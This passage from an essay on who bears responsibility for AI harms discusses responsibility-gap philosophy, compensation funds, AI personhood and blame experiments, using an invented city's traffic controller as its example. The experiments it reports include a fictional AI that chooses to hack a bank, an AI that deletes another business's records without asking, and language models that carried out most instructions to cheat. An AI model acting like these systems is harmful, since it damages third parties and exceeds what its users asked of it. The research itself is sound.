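Governments also plead that they don't understand the technology. This is a fair excuse for some failures to regulate, since a company knows far more about its model than any official does, but a poor one for using a system, which a government can choose not to do. In England, Ofqual also had the expertise. It employed specialists, who tested 11 or 12 versions of the formula on data from previous years.

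The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the four UK exam regulators had worked with integrity but had placed great confidence in what a model could do. They had allowed limited outside challenge to their methods. They had checked results mainly for large groups, although people would predictably object when a student's grade fell far below the one the teacher had given. Avoiding these failings did not require deep technical knowledge. A minister could, for example, have asked what would happen to the best student at a school that had never had an A.

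Even as a regulator, a government can reduce its ignorance by making companies disclose what their systems optimise and report results for different groups, which is much easier than inspecting the systems itself. If it never asks for this information, its ignorance is partly its own choice.

### An excuse for firms

The more serious worry is that companies will try to escape responsibility by saying that the state reviewed and approved their models. The law sometimes accepts this defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients could not bring most state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that federal regulators had approved through their strictest procedure. Regulators are often immune from lawsuits over their own judgements, so an injured patient may have nobody to sue. The court relied on a clause that Congress had written into the law on medical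 devices. The 2026 reviews of AI models rest on an executive order, which can't by itself take away people's rights under state law, but developers have an obvious reason to ask Congress for a similar clause.

The case for holding governments responsible doesn't require that result. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company must respect human rights even if the state neglects its own duties, and the state keeps those duties even if the company behaves well. Blaming one need not reduce the blame on the other. Even if the invented city's government accepted that its request was careless, the operating company would still have watched South's readings climb month after month without telling anyone.

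## The claim that nobody is fully responsible

The cases against designers, firms and governments all assume that somebody could have known what the machine would do. Some philosophers think this is often false of machines that learn. If nobody could have known, it is unfair to blame anyone for the harm South's residents suffered.

### Matthias's argument

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary objects. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual, or common knowledge, tells the user what to expect, and responsibility passes to the user along with control. Matthias thinks machines that learn upset this arrangement. His argument has four steps:

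1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for what it does.
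4. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the work. (Traffic control is one of his examples.)

It follows that there will be more and more harms for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

Most of the paper defends the second step. The author of a conventional program writes every line and can find and fix every error. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. Reinforcement learning reduces their control further, because the system learns by trial and error while it is working. Its makers have to permit errors, or it would stop improving. People often can't supervise the system either. For example, no human could keep up with software that runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower.

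One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns to minimise waiting time. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves very costly. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's overall waiting time will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer can't justly be held responsible for it.

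The first step is the weak one, because blame doesn't normally require anyone to foresee the particular event. A barman who serves ten pints to a customer holding car keys can share the blame for a crash without knowing where it will happen. In the invented city, the designers could not have predicted which streets the controller would fill, or even which district would suffer. But they could have worked out, before the controller learned anything, that the sum of two numbers can fall while one of them rises.

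### Many hands

The political theorist Thompson (1980) offers an older explanation for why nobody seems to be to blame. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. This is the *problem of many hands*. The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation, but Thompson thinks both distort what responsibility means. He would ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly, and then examine that official's excuses one at a time.

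The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She listed four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the power of software companies to own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Boris Johnson blamed the computer when he spoke of a "mutant algorithm", though the formula he was describing did not learn.

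Matthias's problem would remain even if one person built, sold and ran the machine, because that person still could not predict what it would do. A perfectly predictable machine would still leave the problem of many hands. The two problems also need different remedies, since giving one named person the job of checking the results by district would help with the problem of many hands but would not make a learning system easier to predict.

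### Which problem a misspecified objective raises

A misspecified objective mostly raises the problem of many hands. Matthias's argument is about the rules a machine works out for itself, but a misspecified objective is a fault in something people chose.

Matthias's own lift example shows the difference. The executive's wait may have been, as Matthias thinks, an error that the software made while it was still learning. But if fetching him at once would have made 40 other people wait an extra minute each, it would have added 40 minutes of waiting to save 30, so a lift that minimises total waiting time should leave him there. The software would then have worked correctly, and its makers could have prevented the harm by limiting how long any one person waits. The traffic controller has the same flaw because its total also ignores who bears the burden.

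Matthias does say in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative. The invented city had one, but its result was 4 tonnes worse.

His argument fits goal misgeneralization better. In the roadworks example, where the controller learned the wrong goal from unusual traffic, a careful engineer could have read the objective and found nothing wrong. But someone could still have tested the controller on traffic from an ordinary month.

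The problem of many hands does arise in the invented city, but not in an extreme form. Philosophers distinguish a *void*, in which people's combined actions produce an outcome that none of them is individually responsible for, from *fragmented* responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. A thousand drivers who each add a little to the fumes on one street come close to a void, since no single driver could have prevented the pollution by staying at home. But the city government, the designers, the developer and the operating company could each have prevented most or all of the damage to South, so their responsibility is fragmented. The chain of human intent that Hilbert describes may well be unbroken, but here it leads to several people.

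### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that philosophers have treated several problems as one. Matthias wrote about culpability, but people also owe one another explanations, officials owe explanations to the public, and everyone involved with a system has duties before anything goes wrong. AI can weaken each of these four responsibilities separately, and so can large organisations that use no learning machines. The table applies the four gaps to the invented city and gives a remedy for each.

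| Gap | What is missing | In the invented city | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | Each party has a partial excuse | A clear standard of care for each party |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | The operating company can't say why lorries now pass a particular house | Records of what the objective is and why the designers chose it |
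| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | The council bought software whose workings it doesn't know | A contract that makes the developer disclose the objective and the district results |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | Nobody thought it was their job to ask about districts | A named person who has to ask, with the time to do it |

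The gap in active responsibility explains the most here. South's loss began when four parties each assumed that somebody else was responsible for fairness between districts, before there was any question of whom to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their side effects is not her job.

Their account of public accountability also fits the cases involving governments. Officials who dealt with citizens in person used to have much discretion. When a public body automates decisions, much of it moves to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. Neither group usually faces public questions. The Dutch officials who checked risky benefit applications, for example, received a score from the model but no reasons for it.

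Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that fixing one gap can leave the others open. A more explainable controller would not make anyone care about South, and a law that made the developer pay would not by itself lead engineers to ask better questions. They propose designing whole systems, including the people and institutions around the software, for "meaningful human control", so that the systems are aligned with the relevant human reasons and capacities. This aim is attractive but vague, because North's and South's reasons favour different settings of the lights, and somebody still has to decide between them.

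### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. Danaher, a legal scholar, summarises Tigard as arguing that there is no gap whether or not responsibility for a harm leads back to a human. If it does, that person can answer for the harm. If it does not, the demand for a culprit is mistaken, as it would be after a lightning strike.

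In the invented city, responsibility does lead back to humans, so Tigard's conclusion is right about blame. His second possibility is less comforting. Suppose everybody had taken every sensible precaution and South's emissions had still risen to 70 tonnes. The residents would be wrong to blame anyone, but they could still reasonably ask for their €2 million, an explanation and a change to the controller.

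Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) gives a better account of the request for an explanation. It borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would still think the driver callous if he shrugged and drove off. Kiener says the driver is *answerable*. He caused the kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against, so he owes the family an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Many people help to cause the harms done by AI systems and have obligations to guard against them, so Kiener thinks there is an abundance of responsible people and no responsibility gap.

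This describes the invented city well. But his test depends on each party having had an obligation to guard against this kind of harm, which the parties would dispute. The operating company would say that its contract covered only the citywide total. South's residents might also get four explanations but no money, because answerability doesn't include a duty to pay.

### Whether a gap would matter

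Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that they do much harm. On his definition, a gap exists only when a system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system does. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can't control or predict, without trying to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle was. So a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious.

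Königs uses this to answer a common worry, shared by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, that people who can escape blame will stop taking care. If careless people can always be held responsible, then blame, punishment and claims for damages can still deter them. The only people who escape blame through a responsibility gap are those who were careful, and they did nothing that needed to be deterred.

On this view, the question about the invented city is whether the designers resemble the engineer. It counts against them that they never checked what would happen to each district, although the developer's simulator could have shown them. But Königs sets aside the problem of many hands by having one person design, build and operate the vehicle. With four parties, each can argue that checking was another's job, and may have believed it.

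His answer also assumes that people know what due care requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this objection to a similar argument by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, and we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. But engineers broadly agree on what counts as reasonable for a bridge, while the standard for AI is still in dispute. A developer who isn't sure whether it has to test by district may well decide not to, and a court may later find it hard to call that careless.

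Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that an untroubling responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mostly about what "gap" means. Königs grants that if it means a troubling absence of responsibility, he would say there are no gaps.

### Whether a gap could be welcome

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. His argument concerns *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves some wrong behind. For example, a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Handing the decision to another person only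 moves the distress to them, but a machine feels none. Danaher concludes that delegating to machines can spare people a burden that nobody ought to carry. This works only if we also stop looking for a human to blame for the machine's choice.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci had already argued that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher thinks this misses the point of delegation. Two parties who send a dispute to an arbitrator can be fully justified in doing so even if they dislike the ruling.

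The city's choice could be a tragic one, because somebody will breathe dirtier air than they might have done whether the council minimises the total or protects each district. But one of Danaher's conditions is that the machine must engage with the moral trade-off. The controller never weighed the health of South's residents against the 4 tonnes, because the answer was already fixed by its objective. The designers made the choice when they wrote the objective as a sum, but they didn't notice they were making one. That is closer to self-deception, Danaher's first way of coping, than to delegation.

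Another risk is *agency laundering*, in which people hide their part in a decision by passing it through a machine. Danaher discusses this objection, which comes from Rubel, Castro and Pham. Their example is Facebook. After its algorithms helped advertisers target antisemites, the company cited their complexity, although it controlled them and earned money from the advertisements. A council that wanted cleaner air for its supporters in North could do the same with a traffic controller. If choosing an objective is a political decision, as Dobbe and colleagues argue, a responsibility gap would leave South's residents with nobody to vote out.

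### Compensation funds

Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody has to bear the loss. Königs separates blame from a moral duty to compensate and doubts that the duty always depends on blame. Matthias says that when accidents are nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider dealing with harm done by robots through a compensation fund, compulsory insurance and a legal status for the robots themselves.

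Hilbert suggests two existing funds as models. One is the US vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986 and funds with a tax on every dose. A patient who develops a listed injury within a set time after a vaccination doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The law presumes it did unless there is evidence of another cause. About 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding about the cause.

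In the nuclear model, by contrast, the owner of each US power reactor buys private insurance under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and must also contribute to a common pool if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers. This gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety. The insurance and the pool together now provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the owners' liability.

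A fund would pay South sooner than a lawsuit against four parties who blame one another. If 100 cities ran similar controllers, a levy of €20,000 on each would cover the €2 million. The main objection is that a developer that tested its controller by district would pay the same levy as one that didn't, on top of the cost of the tests. The fund might also compensate South every year while the controller went on moving traffic there, since a scheme that pays without establishing what went wrong can't require anyone to fix it. Hilbert recommends such funds as a complement to liability for fault, and the risk of leaving the fault unfixed is a good reason not to use them alone.

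Vaccine injuries and reactor accidents are also easier to recognise than most harm from a bad objective. A vaccinated patient knows the date of the injection, but the Black patients whom the spending algorithm ranked too low could not have known that they had lost a place in a care programme, so they would never have filed a claim. A fund for such cases would have to look for the victims itself, probably by comparing results across groups.

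### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require anyone who supplies or runs an AI system to insure it, as most countries require of drivers. Unlike a flat levy, a premium can vary with the risk. An insurer might charge more for a traffic controller that nobody had tested district by district, or refuse to cover it, which would give the developer a reason to test.

But liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable. If the law required fault and all four parties had been careful, the insurer would owe South nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore needs either a rule that makes someone liable without fault or a policy that pays victims directly. Otherwise it ensures that a defendant who loses can pay, but does not help victims when nobody is liable.

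The main objection is that insurers may not be able to price the risk. They rely on records of past losses and on customers having accidents at different times. AI systems change quickly, and one flawed objective can do the same damage everywhere at once. Nearly all the makers of tools like the spending algorithm had chosen the same proxy, so an insurer covering the whole industry would have faced all the claims together. Before 2019 hardly anyone had noticed the harm, so the insurer would have seen very few claims and might have concluded that the software was safe and set its premiums too low.

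### Legal personhood for AI systems

The most radical remedy is to make the AI system itself liable. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), the law classes AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. But legal persons don't have to be human. The law made companies legal persons, and they can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits.

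Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can assign separately. An AI system could be sued without having the right to vote, and nobody would need to settle whether it is conscious. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no human to sue. They compare the agent to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can seize the ship and sell it to pay for the damage it has done. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

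Alexander and colleagues read the law on ships differently, arguing that suing an object doesn't make it a person. The procedure gives a court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, as in the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, and nobody thought the casks had duties. If they are right, courts might be able to seize an ownerless agent's assets without making the agent a person. But Alexander and colleagues also think that treating some future AI systems as objects will cause serious problems for the law.

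The main objection to personhood is that it could protect the people who build and run the system. Suppose the traffic controller were a legal person with €100,000 in its account. South's residents could win their €2 million case but collect only €100,000, while the developer and the operating company kept their profits. The law could prevent this by requiring the controller to hold €2 million or an insurance policy, but the money would come from the companies, and a court could have ordered them to pay the residents directly. The European Parliament had turned against personhood by 2020, and Hilbert also thinks it unnecessary.

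Personhood makes the most sense for the agent that has outlived its owner, because its earnings may be the only money a victim can recover. The case is weaker for the traffic controller, which has a known developer and operator and a city government that signed the contract.

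## Whom people blame in experiments and surveys

The law treats AI systems as objects, but many people blame them anyway, and those who blame the machine may not blame the people who set its goal. When several parties have contributed to a harm, courts often rely on common sense to decide whose contribution counts as the cause. In American injury trials, jurors with no legal training can make that decision. Researchers have started to study how ordinary people make it, mostly by describing a fictional accident and asking who caused it.

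### An innocent goal and a harmful method

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five such experiments for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their story, a man called Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly" without saying how. The system considers various options, decides by itself that hacking is best, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank. The bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Brown's objective is misspecified because it leaves out the requirement to get the money honestly.

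Fifty people from Britain and the US read the story and rated Brown and the AI system on separate scales from 0 to 100, so a participant could give both 100. On average, participants gave the system 80 as a cause of the losses and Brown 42. For blame, they gave the system 78 and Brown 45. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution, giving 16 without the system and 38 without Brown.

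Later experiments used new participants and changed how much Brown decided. One of them also brought in the system's developer.

| Story | AI system (cause / blame) | Brown (cause / blame) | Developer (cause / blame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown sets the goal and the system picks the method | 80 / 74 | 51 / 50 | Not in the story |
| Brown sets the goal and orders the hacking | 62 / 47 | 82 / 87 | Not in the story |
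| The system picks both the goal and the method | 78 / 73 | 48 / 49 | Not in the story |
| Brown sets the goal; the developer did too little security testing | 73 / 68 | 38 / 36 | 82 / 82 |
| Brown orders the hacking; the developer ignored its own test results | 54 / 49 | 86 / 88 | 78 / 78 |

If Brown orders the hacking, the ratings reverse and participants see him as the main cause. The system still carries out the break-in, so people are not simply blaming whoever acted last. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the change, because people see a system as a tool when it follows an explicit order and as making a choice when it picks its own method. When participants in the first experiment explained their ratings, 26% of their reasons concerned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% rule-breaking.

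The third row fits poorly with Hilbert's view that responsibility depends on who set the objective. In this version, Brown tells the system only that he hopes to raise funds for a political campaign, and it starts to seek money and influence without instruction. Participants gave him almost the same ratings as when he had set the goal. If they had thought that setting the goal mattered much, his ratings should have dropped. People may just give a score near 50 to anyone in the story whose part is hard to judge.

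The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI system told Brown to generate money quickly and he chose to hack the bank. Participants rated Brown 93 as a cause and 94 for blame, and the system 27 and 26. In both versions, they put most of the blame on whoever chose the harmful method. But they blamed a human more than a machine for choosing that method, and also for setting a vague goal.

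These ratings may not carry over to a system like the traffic controller in the invented city. The AI system in the story weighs its options and commits a crime, so people can easily see it as a culprit. A controller that times traffic lights gives people much less reason to talk about intention, and they might look for a human to blame sooner.

### Adding the developer

In the first experiment, participants could not blame the developer, because the researchers asked only about Brown and the AI system. When the developer appeared in the story, it received the highest average ratings of the three parties, unless Brown had ordered the hacking.

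Adding the developer to the story also lowered Brown's ratings, from 51 to 38 as a cause and from 50 to 36 for blame. The AI system's ratings fell by only five or six points, which could easily be chance. The new version also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the system unsupervised, which ought to have counted against him. Adding a second human seems to reduce the blame placed on the first but not on the machine. The evidence is modest, since the falls in Brown's ratings only just reach statistical significance and the comparison is between two separate groups of participants.

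The story also encourages readers to blame the developer, who fell short of technical standards and, according to experts, could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. The experiment therefore shows how people judge a careless developer, but not how they would judge one who had tested thoroughly and missed the problem.

Participants blamed the developer about equally for two kinds of carelessness. They rated its blame at 82 when it had done too little testing, and at 78 when its tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks and it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. The difference is not statistically significant. Criminal law would normally treat the second developer as worse, because it knew of the danger. But Brown had ordered a crime only in the second developer's scenario, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge.

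In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI system as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Brown did the same thing as before, but his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 and his blame rating fell from 50 to 28. A long supply chain might have the same effect. People who hear about a cloud provider, a model maker and a software vendor may think less about the manager who asked for higher profits, even though the manager's role has not changed.

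Carro and Lagnado present their findings as evidence against a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI system acts on its own. This doesn't answer Matthias, who argued that it would be *unfair* to blame the manufacturer, not that nobody would. Carro and Lagnado say they aim to describe and explain judgements, not to say which are right. Their last experiment is a good reason to keep those questions separate. What Brown deserves cannot depend on how many parts the software has, so at least one of the two sets of ratings must be wrong as a measure of it.

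Such ratings are more useful for predicting how a jury or the public will react, and for showing lawyers how much a description can sway them. Even for these purposes the ratings are incomplete, because none of the five experiments asked about a government.

### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

Juries often have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100%, and unlike ratings from 0 to 100, these shares can determine who pays. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault this way as mock jurors, after teaching them a simplified test for negligence that covered lack of care, causation and foreseeability.

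Each juror judged two of four fictional accidents, all of which cost the victim $100,000. One closely resembles a case of a misspecified objective. A restaurant owner gives an AI system the password to a server and asks it to "Fix my restaurant's website". The system finds the server full, assumes delivery records more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them. Most of them belong to a neighbour's electronics shop, which shares the server. The request left out the neighbour's data, much as the traffic controller's objective left out the districts. But the neighbour was careless too, since he ran the server, had not labelled the files and had ignored two emails advising him to make backups.

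In the first of the experiment's three phases, jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, the jurors saw how their percentages would turn into money.

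Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both accidents they judged, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Jurors gave it some fault in about a quarter of all verdicts. This share was much higher for the website (37%) and the leaked manuscript (40%), where the company's product clearly contributed to the harm, than for the other two accidents (16% and 10%), where it did not. Jurors who thought that everyday AI systems can plan or feel gave the AI system barely more fault than other jurors, so that belief explains little of the pattern.

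Some jurors treated the AI system as independent of the company. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but added that the system "can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

How often people blame a machine depends heavily on how researchers put the question. Three-quarters of these verdicts gave the machine no fault, while participants in the hacking experiment gave it an average of 78 for blame. But the mock jurors had learned a legal definition of fault, and any share they gave the machine had to come from somebody else. They also read about accidents, not about a system that had decided to rob a bank.

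### Why the estimate runs from 27% to 73%

When jurors could no longer blame the AI system, they had to reassign its share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when that share passes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Such leakage is hard to count, as three jurors who began with identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript illustrate.

| Verdict (% of fault) | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
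|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, second phase | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, second phase | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A moved the machine's entire 15% of the fault to the company, so no blame leaked. Juror C assigned less fault to the company than before and far more to the victim, so blame leaked under any definition.

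Juror B only scaled up everyone's share so that the total was again 100%. Of the 85 points that had gone to people and companies, the victim had 10, the user 35 and the company 40. Dividing each by 85 gives about 12%, 41% and 47%. This case is difficult because the victim and the user both ended up with more fault than they started with, which looks like leakage, even though the balance among the three did not change.

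The estimate is 73% if verdicts like Juror B's count as leakage and 27% if they don't. By the broader count, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI system some fault: to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. By the narrower count it leaked in 26 of 95. (Two verdicts drop out because they had given the AI system all the fault, which leaves nothing to scale up.)

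The choice between the counts is partly a moral one. The 73% figure depends on the assumption that a company should answer for everything its AI system does, as an employer answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues give arguments for this view but don't endorse it, and anyone who rejects it will see no error in Juror B's verdict. The 27% figure is better evidence of error because it depends on a weaker assumption, that learning a fact about the law shouldn't change how the remaining parties compare with one another. In many US states, a victim's compensation shrinks in proportion to the victim's own fault, so Juror C's second verdict would cut the author's maximum award from $90,000 to $75,000, even though the author had done nothing new.

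Leakage looks less common as a share of all 389 verdicts, at 18% by the broader count and 7% by the narrower one, because most of those verdicts had assigned the machine no fault to pass on. Some jurors might also have changed their minds on a second look regardless of what the researchers told them, though reminders of their earlier answers should have limited this.

In the third phase, the researchers told some jurors about rules with thresholds, where a small change in fault can greatly change what a party pays or receives. One was joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of those liable. Few jurors adjusted their verdicts to take advantage of these rules. Among those told about them, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only about rules without thresholds. Several of the jurors whose verdicts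 crossed a threshold offered a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money.

Real juries may behave differently. All the mock jurors had university degrees, and they decided alone, without hearing lawyers or witnesses. Half of them finished the whole exercise within about 48 minutes, a small fraction of the time the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* spent on one case. Real verdict forms have no line for the AI system, so nobody can see whether jurors privately blame it or which party they assign that blame to instead. Earlier experiments don't settle how common it is to blame an AI system. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more.

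### Vagueness on purpose

In the hacking experiments, participants rated Brown's blame at 87 when he ordered the break-in and 50 when he only asked for money. Anyone who wants a profitable but dishonest result therefore has a reason to be vague about the method. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take advantage of this.

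In a simple game, participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so a participant who saw a 2 and reported a 6 gained four extra cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents to an honest player and 60 cents to one who always reported a 6. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others had a machine do it and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

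| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Typed in each result | About 95% |
| Machine, explicit rules | Said what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Machine, training examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports for it to learn from | About 50% |
| Machine, broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

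The rates were nearly the same in two experiments, one with 597 people and another with 801. In the larger one, participants could choose whether to use the machine, and the rates for the machine cover only the half or so who did. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral reluctance to lie. Somebody who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while somebody who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money without stating it. This explanation is plausible, but when the researchers asked participants about feelings such as guilt, they found no clear pattern in the answers. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the results with explicit rules, since a quarter of the participants who wrote them spelled out a lie.

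Although only 15% of participants counted as honest, fewer than 85% may have meant to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accurate end as honest. A person who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, and some participants may have seen the middle of the dial as a reasonable compromise. The main results held when the researchers compared how much people overstated their rolls, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial, so the broad goal probably did encourage cheating.

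A vague objective is therefore not always an innocent mistake. In this game, the machine could raise profit only by misreporting the rolls, which was easy to see. The participants who turned the dial knew enough to be responsible for the result, although they never asked the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues see similar risks in business. They cite a rent-pricing algorithm that its sellers advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued the algorithm's maker in 2024.

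But many bad objectives are honest mistakes. The makers of the health-spending algorithm, for example, had no obvious reason to want sicker patients to miss out. An investigator can't tell from the wording of an objective whether it was an honest mistake. Suppose an official in the invented city suspected that the controller would push traffic into South, and asked for "lower exhaust emissions" so that nobody could say she had ordered it. Her request would read exactly like an honest one. The investigator would have to find out what she expected, what she stood to gain and whether she had avoided asking a question because she could guess the answer.

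The form of the instruction also matters. In later experiments with the same game, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating. They were about as likely to ask a human assistant to cheat as to ask a machine, but the machines complied more often. Across the dice game and a second game about paying tax, human assistants carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out roughly 60% to 95%, though newer models may be more reluctant.

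Delegating to a machine may also work as an excuse afterwards. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which players could rely on their own score in a set of logic puzzles or on the performance of an agent, and the choice affected somebody else's pay. The agent was another person for some players and an algorithm for others. Other participants could then punish or reward the players. The paper concludes that artificial agents may help people evade punishment. If so, people who want to avoid blame have two reasons to give a machine a broad goal, because they don't have to state what they want and others may punish them less when it happens.

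Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people easily claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. For the traffic controller, this might mean a screen that shows the forecast for each district before anyone can approve the objective. An official who approved 70 tonnes for South could not then say she had only asked for cleaner air.

### What experts expect of developers and governments

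Experts put the responsibility elsewhere. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing each of 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Experts rated only the risks they knew about.

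Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. So did "governance actors", a category that combines governments, regulators and standards bodies, for most risks. Members of the public whom AI affects received 2 or 3. In its results, the report assigns users "moderate" responsibility at most, but in its discussion it assigns them moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The experts thought users and the public were the most vulnerable to harm, but did not hold them primarily responsible for preventing it.

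Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of an obligation to address a risk, the ability to do so, and influence over whether the harm happens. This is closest to a forward-looking duty, so the ratings do not measure blame. An expert who gave governments a 5 may have meant that they ought to act or that they have the power to, and the researchers acknowledge that their question did not separate the two. The difference matters because an actor may be able to fix a problem that it has no duty to fix.

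This helps explain an apparent conflict with the mock jurors, who gave the electronics shop owner an average of 41% of the fault for his lost data once they could no longer blame the AI system. The jurors were judging one careless man after an accident, while the experts were asked who should protect the public in general, so both could be right. The experts also could not hold an AI system responsible, since all seven actors were people or institutions.

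The survey's categories don't fit the invented city well. The city's developer sells software for one purpose, so the high ratings for general-purpose developers don't apply to it. The city government would count partly as a deployer, as would the Dutch tax authority. The ratings for governance actors concern making and enforcing rules, so they support only half the case for holding governments responsible.

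Expert opinion is good evidence about who can prevent or detect a flaw, because people who work on AI systems know better than most whether a developer can correct it before release or a user can spot it afterwards. Their views on obligation carry less weight, because knowing how a system works doesn't tell anyone who ought to pay to fix it. Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement about responsibility as "largely normative". It is about how much weight to give to nearby and distant causes, and more data would not resolve it. The panel was also partly self-selected, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. Even a representative panel could agree that developers are best placed to prevent a harm and still disagree about whether a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution should pay for it.

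## Whether firms should pay for harm they could not have foreseen

When a developer tests its system sensibly and the system still does harm, the law's two main ways of dealing with the loss, negligence and strict liability, lead to different results. If everyone in the invented city had behaved sensibly, South's residents would bear their €2 million loss under negligence, since nobody can guard against a danger they had no means of foreseeing. Under strict liability, the developer might have to compensate them, though they would usually have to show that its product was defective.

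### How much a firm has to foresee

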